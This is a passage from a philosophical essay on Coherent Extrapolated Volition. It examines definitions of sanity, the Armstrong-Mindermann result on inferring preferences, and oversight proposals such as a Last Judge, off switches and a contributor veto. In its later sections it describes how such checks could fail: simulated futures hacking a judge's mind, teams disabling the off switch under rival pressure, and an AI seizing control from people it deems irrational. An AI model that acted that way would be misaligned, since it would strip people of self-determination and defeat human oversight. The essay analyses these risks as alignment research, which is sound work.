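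Most people will share that intuition, but it is a judgment about what pain gives us reason to avoid, and so about what we should want. CEV can correct the man in Parfit's version without that judgment, because he will regret on Tuesday what he arranged on Monday, and the extrapolation already takes predictable regret into account. But this gives CEV no grounds to correct someone who would choose the Tuesday agony and feel no regret even while he suffered it.

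### Desires that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding formal condition in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings all the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it could affect what she wants. The information is whatever the science of her day and public evidence support. Nobody flatters, shames, rewards or punishes her along the way. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it.

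Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. A boy bitten by a dog may grow up afraid of all dogs. If he repeatedly pictures how rarely dogs bite, and nothing bad happens, his fear should fade. Brandt hoped the same process would weaken aversions that parents had instilled without any basis in experience, and an exaggerated craving for money that began in a poor childhood. He called the process value-free because no one tells the person what to want at any stage.

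That claim is fair, but cognitive psychotherapy might not change Caligula. If he enjoys picturing suffering, each session reinforces his desire instead of weakening it. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if no amount of information would extinguish it, because facts and logic have then influenced it as much as they can. By the same reasoning, a fear of dogs acquired so early in life that it can't fade would be rational.

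The treatment can also destroy desires that seem healthy. Suppose Ruth loves dinner with friends but would lose her appetite for it if she kept picturing what was going on in everyone's intestines. She hasn't made any mistake. Brandt can't dismiss the facts about digestion as irrelevant, because on his account information is relevant if thinking about it would change what she wants.

David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that we can represent the same fact in many ways, and that these can affect our desires differently. For example, a photograph of one starving child may move Ruth more than a table of famine deaths, although the table contains more information. The instruction to represent the facts vividly doesn't determine which she should look at, or for how long. An AI treating Ruth would have to decide, and its decisions could shape which desires survived. If it chose whatever would bring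 out the best in her, it would already need to know what was best.

### Borrowing a standard from medicine

Doctors already distinguish healthy minds from disordered ones, so the programmers might borrow their standard. The simplest medical idea is statistical normality, on which a sane person is one whose mind is much like most people's. This favors whatever most people happen to want, even though wants aren't part of the definition. If nine people in ten would keep slaves, the tenth is abnormal by this standard. Someone also has to choose the population for comparison and decide how unusual is too unusual, and a strict cutoff could exclude people like Gandhi.

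Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, offered a more careful account in 1977. On his view, the function of a part of the body or mind is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. A person has a disease if some part does this much less efficiently than is typical for people of the same age and sex. Boorse thought biologists could establish this without making value judgments.

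Even if Boorse is right, his definition doesn't classify cruelty as a disease. Caligula might live to ninety and have thirty children. Some researchers have proposed that psychopathy, a lasting lack of empathy and remorse, is an evolved strategy for exploiting people who trust others. If they are right, a psychopath's mind may be working just as evolution shaped it to, while a gentle monk who has never felt sexual desire may have a dysfunction. Deciding that good biological function qualifies a person to help choose the future is a value judgment. Boorse's account doesn't imply it, and he carefully separated the claim that someone has a disease from any claim about how to treat that person.

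In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, openly included a value judgment in his definition of a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism in the mind fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Because he required dysfunction as well as harm, Wakefield could reject diagnoses that merely enforced local opinion. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease he named drapetomania. On Wakefield's account they had no disorder, since wanting to escape slavery doesn't mean that any part of the mind has failed.

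Wakefield's definition gives less protection when a culture admires cruelty. Suppose Caligula's capacity for sympathy is broken. If his society regards sympathy as a weakness, it won't see the loss as a harm, so under the definition he has no disorder. The programmers could use their own standard of harm instead of his society's, but then they would be deciding what is good for him.

The history of psychiatry shows how much can depend on how sanity is defined. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder until December 1973, and about 58 per cent of the members who voted the following year supported its removal. If programmers in 1970 had defined sanity by the association's manual, their AI would have extrapolated gay people toward being straight. Better biology alone would not have corrected the error, because the members also disagreed about whether there was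 anything wrong with being gay.

Psychiatrists mostly need to decide whom to treat and how, and their definitions may work well enough for that. But most of the people who said in a survey that evil people should feel unbearable pain forever presumably have no psychiatric diagnosis.

### Knowing right from wrong

In a 1987 essay on responsibility, the philosopher Susan Wolf gave a definition of sanity that excludes cruel people. She imagined JoJo, the favorite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grew up watching his father at work and came to admire him. Once in power, he sends people to prison or has them tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers wholeheartedly that he does.

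Wolf doubted that JoJo is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. She defined sanity as, roughly, the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong. Her definition follows the 1843 English legal test for insanity. She acknowledged that it is normative, because we can't apply it without a view of what is right.

Wolf meant her definition of sanity to settle whom to blame, and using it to decide whose wishes count would be drastic. She suggested that slaveholders of the 1850s and Germans who grew up under the Nazis might be less than fully sane by her definition. If we are as wrong about something as the slaveholders were about slavery, and as unable to see it, we may fail the test too.

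Using her definition in CEV would also be circular if, as Yudkowsky thinks, "right" refers to the speaker's reflective standard. The AI would then need the programmers' extrapolated volitions before it could decide whose volitions to extrapolate. A moral realist avoids this circularity, but if he trusts the AI to discover what is right, he has little reason to consult people's wishes.

### Fred without his scruples

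Yudkowsky's own approach is to judge each person by wishes that person already has. Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so the AI can leave his plan to kill Steve out of his volition without being told that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely edited their own minds, Fred's regret would seem as ordinary as his regret at opening the wrong box, and we would count the correction as a short extrapolation instead of a medium one.

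A second Fred might hate Steve just as much but be proud of it. He has studied a complete record of his own emotions, and nothing in it surprised him. He thinks a man who can't hate is a coward, and if he could edit his mind, he would make the hatred last longer. He has no wish that the AI could use against his plan. JoJo is much the same, and because the condition is formal, both of them satisfy it.

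A wish to be better can also make a person worse. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but believes he is doing wrong. He decides to report Jim, then finds he can't do it. If an AI made Huck more like the person he wished he were at that moment, it might strengthen his conscience and weaken his sympathy. More knowledge might save Jim, because Huck learned his morals from people who were wrong about nearly everything to do with slaves. But Jim's safety would then depend on what Huck would learn rather than on the kind of person he wishes he were.

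Most of us assume that Fred's hope of becoming kinder represents him better than his hatred does. We are much less inclined to say that Huck's conscience represents him better than his sympathy does, even though Huck, like Fred, has a desire that he disowns. Arbital's version of extrapolation gives people greater self-control, and Arbital concedes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. If we answer that the kinder part should be in control, we have added a value of our own. A rule that the disowning part always wins would be formal, but it would favor Huck's conscience over his sympathy.

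### Starting from where one stands

The programmers might try to avoid choosing a definition of "sane" by asking people what they would mean by the word if they were saner. That question is as circular as Yudkowsky's question about being "flongier", but the circularity is harder to notice because "sane" is a familiar word.

His solution was to start from Ruth's present judgment and let her improve her definition of sanity in rounds. The AI tracks how far each round has moved her from her original self, and she may eventually reach a definition that she would choose again.

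The place where Ruth stops can depend on where she starts. Suppose she is trying to decide how merciful a wise judge should be, and *x* is the weight she now gives to mercy, from 0 to 1. In each round she consults three advisers. Because she chooses people who seem wise to her, each of them has a probability *x* of favoring mercy. She then takes the probability that most of them favor mercy as her new weight, which is

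3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³ = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

If she starts at 0.55, she moves to about 0.57, 0.61 and 0.66, and is above 0.98 after seven rounds. If she starts at 0.45, she is below 0.02 by then. In both cases Ruth uses the same method and ends up sure of her definition, though the starting points are only 0.1 apart.

A different way of revising her views could make her starting point irrelevant. Suppose that in every round some argument moves her halfway from her current view to 0.6. Her view will then converge on 0.6, even if she began at 0. Nobody knows which of these models is closer to how people reflect on wisdom or sanity. Very likely each model fits some of our views.

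Yudkowsky discussed the flongy regress while answering Samantha Atkins, who had asked whether a rare individual might have a better vision of the future than humanity as a whole. He granted that people widely see some individuals as wiser and kinder than others, but he strongly disliked the idea of giving them more weight because "it smacks of disenfranchisement". If humanity's extrapolated wishes favored such a scheme, the criteria for wisdom and kindness would have to come from a majority of those wishes. He said the AI shouldn't look for people who consider themselves wise, and that programmers who wrote in their own criteria would be "taking over the world by proxy".

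His objection applies equally to using a test of sanity to decide who has a say. He also asked what would happen if the best people weren't good enough. The AI would have to extrapolate them further, and if extrapolation can improve them, it might as well improve everyone. That is a good reply to someone who wants to exclude the foolish, but it doesn't help with JoJo, who may be no better after extrapolation than before.

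### Telling a wish from a mistake

To extrapolate a person's volition, an AI must first know which of their actions express their wishes and which are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that an AI can't learn this from behavior alone. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do.

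They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. A planner *p* turns a reward function into behavior, and contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. A policy *π* lists what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behavior if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

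Suppose that whenever Ruth can choose between cake and fruit, she eats cake. An AI could explain this in several ways.

| How she plans | What she is said to want | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | Cake 1, fruit 0 | She likes cake and acts rationally |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | Cake −1, fruit 0 | She hates cake and always does what she wants least |
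| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Cake 0, fruit 0 | She wants nothing and acts from habit |

All three explanations predict that she will eat cake. More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation, including what she would say if asked. If she says she loves cake, a planner that always works against her wishes could have produced those words too.

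Any explanation of Ruth's behavior can be reversed. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. So whatever an AI concludes that Ruth wants, a theory on which she wants the exact opposite fits her behavior equally well. Indeed, for any reward function, some planner would lead her to act as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

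An AI that picks the wrong explanation could do enormous harm, because it would work hard to give Ruth what she doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best one available. If an AI doesn't know the true reward function, then whatever it does, its regret on some reward function will be at least half of the worst possible.

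When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. An AI can build all the explanations in the table from Ruth's policy with a few extra instructions. Any explanation must be able to generate her policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest, and reversing a sensible explanation adds only a couple of minus signs. Someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation had the shortest code, but they would first need to know which explanation was right. Taking account of how long the program runs doesn't solve the problem either.

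Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Besides knowing that this bias exists, the AI needs to know how strong it is for each person and each product, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which answers to certain gambling puzzles are rational, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them. So any account of Ruth's mistakes partly reflects the background of whoever wrote it.

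### What the result leaves open

People may still have preferences, and an AI may still be able to learn them. We judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share some normative assumptions that we did not get from observation alone, such as beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that an AI with a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

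The result also concerns what people do, not how their brains produce it. In a poker example, Alice holds a hand that only four tens would beat, and she bets against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm him by losing and think his confidence means he has the tens. She makes the same bet in both cases. If we could see how her brain chose the bet, we might find that she was calculating from the cards and ignoring Bob's manner, which would suggest that she wanted the money.

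But we would first have to know which part of the program stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner, and nobody has labeled the parts of a brain in this way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless we could also turn the model into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases.

Critics have since replied that the argument would also count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and we could split those absurdly too, by saying that the universe began empty and that its only law is a complete list of everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The critics add that Armstrong and Mindermann have not ruled out that the reasonable explanation of a person is the simplest way to generate her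 behavior. We seem to reason like this at times. If a man says he cares about the poor but gives only when people are watching, and only to charities that do no good, the simplest theory is that he wants to look generous.

The critics are right that the reasonable explanation might be simpler than the conjecture claims. But this doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as whatever it reverses. And while physicists can ignore an absurd theory that makes the same predictions as theirs, an AI meant to help Ruth can't, because it would treat her very differently if it concluded that she hated cake.

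We could rule out the absurd explanations in the table by having the AI make a modest assumption, that people usually get closer to what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes a Ruth who always defeats her own wishes and a Ruth who has none. But we still couldn't tell whether she loves cake or wants to be thin and keeps giving in to temptation, because both are ordinary ways to be, and in both cases she would do better than chance.

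Extrapolation requires answers to questions like these. Omar's piety may be one of his deepest values or a habit he has never examined, and the second Fred's hatred may be a preference or a malfunction. The programmers could settle each case by adding more assumptions, but they might end up writing most of the answer themselves.

A later forum post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, compares the way we attribute preferences to people with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance." Dennett proposed that we treat something as a rational agent when that helps us predict what it will do. The post describes a "preference stance," which we take to find out what people want so that we can satisfy it. We can test the intentional stance by checking its predictions, but if two theories of Ruth's preferences predict the same behavior, we can't use that test to decide which one to follow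 in helping her.

Mistakes about sanity are especially dangerous in an AI that acts on its diagnosis. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI serving an irrational person would often do best, by its own measure, by taking control away from him or turning him into a perfect maximizer of whatever it thinks he wants. Their mathematics has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that would count against this. If the AI has mistaken Omar's faith for a bias, it may count removing his faith as helping him.

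According to Arbital, programmers probably couldn't define CEV's terms themselves and would have to build an AI that could learn the meanings from them. This seems more promising than any definition from philosophy or medicine, because people can often recognize a mistake they can't define. But the AI would learn its teachers' idea of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, so an AI that learned from only one group could misread the other.

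## Checking the outcome before it takes effect

Programmers who can't define sanity may still recognize a terrible future. They could have the AI work out what it would do, show someone the result, and let the AI act only if that person agrees.

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would be a tolerant, broad-minded person chosen by the programmers, who would look once at the predicted outcome and return a 1 to go ahead or a 0 to stop. To give this one-bit answer, she would only have to notice that something shouldn't happen. If she could also ask for changes, such as more art or fewer wild animals, she would be writing the future herself, and everyone would have to trust her taste.

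Yudkowsky hadn't decided whether CEV needs a Last Judge. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until he had seen it work better than he did, so the programmers shouldn't commit to running the AI permanently until it is much better than they are at checking that such an AI works sensibly. He left it to further research whether that check includes inspection by a human. He also had a narrower job for the judge, who would make sure the AI's answer made sense if the AI had to try more than one way of extrapolating people before it found any agreement.

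Arbital suggests cutting the judge off from the programmers, so that if she returns a 0, they learn only that she rejected the outcome. They then couldn't use her objections to adjust the design to suit themselves. For example, she might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she returns a 0. But the explosives would also affect her decision, because she would have to die to stop a future that was pleasant for her and dreadful for somebody else.

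### An off switch but no steering wheel

Yudkowsky gave the programmers much the same power as the judge. He thought tampering with a running CEV would amount to taking over the world, but that nobody was obliged to run one. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. The programmers could shut the AI down, vote on it as a team, or leave the decision to a Last Judge. Eventually they would have to start it irrevocably and give up any special role. Until then they could refuse, and he thought refusing would leave humanity no worse off than before.

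However, if the programmers could keep rejecting designs until they got the future they wanted, they might as well have written it themselves. Yudkowsky therefore allowed them about three attempts. Choosing one of *n* options takes log₂ *n* bits, so three attempts give the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while sixteen would give them 4 bits. He thought that they should rethink their whole strategy after the first failure, and that if they needed more than three attempts they were incompetent, even if they saved the human species.

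Counting bits measures how many options the programmers have, but not how much the options differ. One bit is enough to choose between paradise and hell. For the second and third attempts, Yudkowsky suggested extrapolating an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization made up only of very nice people. Somebody would have to decide what counts as nice. A programmer who fell back on these imaginary people would stay within the 1.6-bit limit but would be putting his own moral judgment into the design, which CEV was supposed to make unnecessary.

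### Why Yudkowsky left out a list of rights

Most people would rather rely on a list of rights than on one judge. Christian Rovner, the questioner who feared a coercive majority, pressed Yudkowsky on this. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner said he wanted it to have power over the minority, not over him. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would already build individual choice into the AI's structure. Rovner supposed he must be a pure libertarian, and said he was worried that CEV could coerce people at all.

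Yudkowsky could offer only the Last Judge, who would have to approve the outcome before the AI acted, or whatever other check the theory turned out to require. He saw no other protection that didn't amount to taking over the world, since either humanity determines the outcome or the programmers do. He thought that if he began adding a bill of rights, the al-Qaeda programmers in his story would sharply advise him to stop.

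Rovner protested that he wasn't imposing his libertarianism on anyone, because libertarianism is about not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism itself on humankind. Yudkowsky admitted that his own design is wrong if libertarianism is correct. He had once held a strict version of libertarianism that ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure of it. He preferred to start with a collective wish because people could still move from it to an individual arrangement. Rovner still felt uncomfortable, and Yudkowsky replied that no one had promised moral caution would be comfortable.

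Rovner could have made a stronger argument. A rule that stops people from coercing one another and a machine that lets them do it are not equal impositions, at least for the person being coerced. People can also leave a collective arrangement only if the majority lets them. If 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity wants to control the other 20 per cent, the arrangement may be as permanent as any list of rights.

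But a list of rights could also be badly wrong. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gave every infant its own extrapolated wish. He argued that the intention for an infant to become human comes from its parents and genes, not from anything in a six-month-old's mind. The AI might turn the infant into some strange super-infant instead, and people who care enough about individual rights might approve. He imagined the Last Judge looking at the weeping parents, reading the wise philosophical arguments for what had happened to their children, and deciding whether to shut down the AI. He didn't expect this outcome, but he doubted he could answer ten such questions correctly.

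If the rights are left out, somebody therefore still has to make a moral judgment. The judge gets only one look, whereas the programmers could have debated a list of rights for years. She sees a particular future, though, so she doesn't have to foresee every case. But if she doesn't care about some right, nobody else at that stage will protect it.

### The ancient Greeks as judges

Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who are modest enough to build a CEV. If they look at the result, they will see a future without glorious deaths in battle and be horrified. They may then reject it and lose the moral progress the procedure was supposed to give them. If they refuse to look on principle, a mistake in their design may turn the world into paperclips, an outcome any of them would have recognized as wrong at a glance.

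Neither of the obvious standards for the judge works well. If she uses her present standard, she may veto moral progress, since even an excellent future will probably contain something that shocks her. If she decides that extrapolated people know better than she does, she will approve whatever they want, so the check is useless.

The judge could avoid part of this dilemma by answering an easier question. She could agree beforehand to return a 0 only if people are dead or begging for release, and to ignore whether she would like to live in that future. This would catch many technical failures, since even a Greek who is wrong about battle can tell a city from a heap of paperclips. It would do less about moral failures, because the victims may not look like victims to her. A Greek judge, for example, might see nothing unusual in a future full of slaves and approve it.

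### Which mistake can people undo?

A judge can err by rejecting a good outcome or approving a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of outcomes are bad, and that the judge rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones and 50 per cent of the good ones. For 1,000 outcomes, the results would be as follows.

| | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She approves** | 450 | 10 | 460 |
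| **She rejects** | 450 | 90 | 540 |

Five in 6 of her rejections are wrong, because 450 of the 540 outcomes she rejects are good. But only 10 of the 460 outcomes she approves are bad, about 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if nobody checked.

A wrong yes is probably permanent, because the AI then acts and the programmers can no longer stop it. After a wrong no, they can try again, provided that nothing terrible happens in the meantime. To compare the two, let a good outcome be worth 1, a bad one −*b*, and a rejection *s*. Without the judge, the 1,000 outcomes are worth 900 − 100*b* in total. With her, they are worth 450 − 10*b* + 540*s*. So she improves matters if

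*b* > 5 − 6*s*.

If a rejection is worth 0 (*s* = 0), the judge is worth having only if a bad outcome is more than 5 times as bad as a good one is good (*b* > 5). If the programmers are very likely to succeed later, *s* might be 0.8, and *b* only has to be more than 0.2. If someone else will probably build something awful while the programmers reconsider, *s* might be −0.5, and *b* has to be more than 8.

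Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, gave reasons to expect a low value of *s*. If Yudkowsky's institute found that CEV didn't work and did not go ahead, others could still build superintelligent machines by different methods. Hibbard expected Google, IBM or the U.S. Department of Defense to build them first, because they had far more money. He read Yudkowsky as advising people to stay out of politics, but thought that even a political campaign to stop these rivals would probably fail, because voters would gain so much from smarter machines.

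This weakens Yudkowsky's assurance that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off. He was comparing humanity's position after a refusal with its position before the project, when the same rivals were already at work. But if a good outcome was refused rather than approved, people could lose everything.

Rivals would also put pressure on a team to disable the judge's off switch. Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, describes sensible people who do this. The check keeps stopping their AI, a rival is about to launch something dreadful, and they conclude that the check is probably faulty. This could seem reasonable given the judge's invented error rates. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the team's method is unsound and produces only bad outcomes, and that otherwise it produces only good ones. If the judge's errors are independent, each rejection multiplies the odds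 that the method is unsound by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After three rejections, the chance that it is unsound is about 39 per cent. The team would be right to think that the judge was probably mistaken, but launching the AI would still carry a 39 per cent risk of a bad outcome.

The same numbers are a reason to limit the number of attempts. If the judge approves the first attempt, the chance that it is bad is about 2 per cent. That chance rises to about 7 per cent if she rejects two attempts before approving one, and to about 93 per cent if she rejects eleven. Arbital also warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

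Hibbard also objected to working out a "final" volition in advance. He wanted a superintelligence that kept interacting with people and learned what made them happy or unhappy in the long run. A mistaken approval might then be easier to correct. His criticism is partly unfair, since CEV may replace itself if people turn out to want that, but it does apply to a judge who checks the outcome only once. Continuing feedback could also fail, because a superintelligence might change the world faster than people could respond. It might also change the people themselves, and their happiness would then be poor evidence that it was treating them well.

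### What looking could do to the judge

People who know what the AI will do may be tempted to override it. They can also agree on CEV more easily while nobody knows whose hopes it will disappoint. Yudkowsky wanted the al-Qaeda programmers in his example to go on imagining the triumph of Islam, because they might meddle if they discovered that everyone would end up an atheist. If they had to appoint a Last Judge, he would have advised them to set up many safeguards. This reasoning is a little uncomfortable because it relies on people accepting a procedure they might reject if they knew the result.

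The judge may also change her mind because of what she sees. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that directly hack the mind of anyone who examines it. Ordinary persuasion could be enough, since a future full of brilliant people will contain brilliant defenses of whatever they do. If these defenses persuade a judge who was appalled at first, she would find it hard to tell whether she had learned something or just lost an argument to cleverer people.

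She also can't look at everything. Suppose the future contains a trillion people, a million of whom are in agony. If she examines 1,000 lives at random, her chance of seeing even one person in agony is about 0.1 per cent. She could ask to see the worst lives instead, but she might then reject many good futures because of a few unhappy people. If she lets the AI decide what is important enough to show her, she has to trust the machine she is supposed to be checking.

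### A vote by the people who built it

An Arbital entry that Yudkowsky and others last revised in August 2023 describes a procedure in which extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the project check the outcome, so no living person has to look at it. The procedure is meant for the case in which a selfish majority would approve of keeping artificial people as slaves.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, as though nobody were going to check the result.
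2. It extrapolates the contributors, with more weight for those who contributed more. Their combined volition votes yes or no on everyone's CEV, but can't amend it.
3. If the vote is yes, the AI carries out everyone's CEV.
4. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but removes the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
5. The contributors' volition votes on this fallback, and the AI carries it out if the vote is yes.
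6. If the vote is no again, the AI shuts down safely. People then think again, or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

The procedure has only three possible outcomes, so the contributors have at most 1.6 bits of influence, the amount Yudkowsky allowed the programmers in 2004.

The AI also has to delete any concern that the people it extrapolates have about being checked by the votes, because otherwise a vote could influence their wishes before anyone cast it. Suppose the contributors would accept any future worth at least 0.3 to them, and the future the majority really wants is worth only 0.1 to them. A majority that knew about the vote might offer them 0.31 to avoid a veto. The contributors would then be bargaining over the details of the future, when they are supposed to have only a veto.

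For the same reason, the AI deletes the contributors' thoughts about what would happen if they said no. If everyone's CEV is worth 0.6 to them and they expect 0.8 from the fallback, they have a reason to reject a decent future to get a better one. Under Arbital's proposal, they are supposed to decide only whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow.

The AI may not be able to remove these thoughts cleanly. People decide what they can tolerate partly by considering the alternatives, so a contributor who can't consider them may not know how to vote. The AI would also have to tell which of her thoughts are strategic and which are principled, which is much like telling a wish from a mistake.

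Extrapolated contributors are less likely than the Greeks to veto moral progress. But the AI produces these voters by much the same method it uses to produce the outcome they judge, so one error could spoil both. Cederborg gives an example in which designers want an extrapolated version of Steve to be the judge, but are wrong about what kind of thing a human mind is. They extrapolate something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The resulting mind understands their error perfectly and knows that it didn't come from a human, so it is very uncomfortable interfering with anything humans have started and approves an AI that wants to hurt Steve as much as possible.

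Designers might try to prevent this by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced him. Cederborg argues that this could make things worse, because the requirement favors a mind that approves of any method that produces it. The requirement also excludes judges who can see what is wrong with the method, and those judges are the most likely to notice the same flaw in the AI's goal.

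Suppose that an extrapolated judge, being harder to shock, rejects only 10 per cent of good outcomes. Suppose also that half of all bad outcomes result from an error that affects the judge too, so he approves all of those, and that he catches 90 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 outcomes, he approves 810 good ones and 55 bad ones. About 6 per cent of the outcomes he approves are bad, compared with 2 per cent for the first judge, though he rejects far fewer good outcomes. Cederborg doesn't object to having such a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sane driver but dangerous to one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

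### Whether the people left out can complain

Arbital says the fallback has a kind of poetic justice. If it is all right to act unilaterally, the contributors can ask why they can't unilaterally remove the parts of people that would act that way. Arbital imagines that Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the contributors altruistically include the version of her that would act against them if it had power. They can reply that they will try it, but that if it turns out badly enough, she will have no grounds for rebuking them.

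This is a good reply to someone who thinks that having power entitles him to do as he likes. He may hate what the contributors do to him, but he can't call it unfair. They may still be treating him wrongly, though, and someone with better principles could object on his behalf. We don't usually think, for example, that a thief loses all his property rights because he ignores other people's.

Some of the people affected could also object on their own behalf without contradicting themselves. A ruler, for example, might ignore what people want because he is sure he knows what is good for them. Under Arbital's summary, the AI would remove only those who would act without any concern for others, so it would keep him. Under the detailed version, it would remove decision processes that wouldn't bother to extrapolate others' wishes "or care about their welfare", which could mean that failing either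 test is enough. If the AI removed him, he could say that he never thought power alone justified anything, and that removing him will harm the people he wanted to help. Someone who would prevent extreme suffering whatever anyone else wanted could say the same.

The test also depends on what people would do with unchecked power, rather than what they have done. Omar may know he would become a tyrant if nobody could stop him, and support limits on his own power for that reason. He doesn't think his tyranny would be acceptable, so the contributors can't accuse him of inconsistency if he objects to losing his say. But the AI is supposed to remove parts of people, not whole people. If it could remove only Omar's tyrannical streak, he might be grateful. Removing the streak would be much easier to defend than excluding him, provided it can be separated from the rest of his mind.

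The contributors don't have to pass this test before they vote. In Arbital's scenario they belong to the decent minority, but if they were the selfish ones, they might find the wishes of a kind humanity intolerable and vote against both versions. Their vote could stop the AI but couldn't make it serve them. Arbital argues that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built. That is a reasonable defense of refusing to take part, but it is weaker if somebody else will soon build a worse AI.
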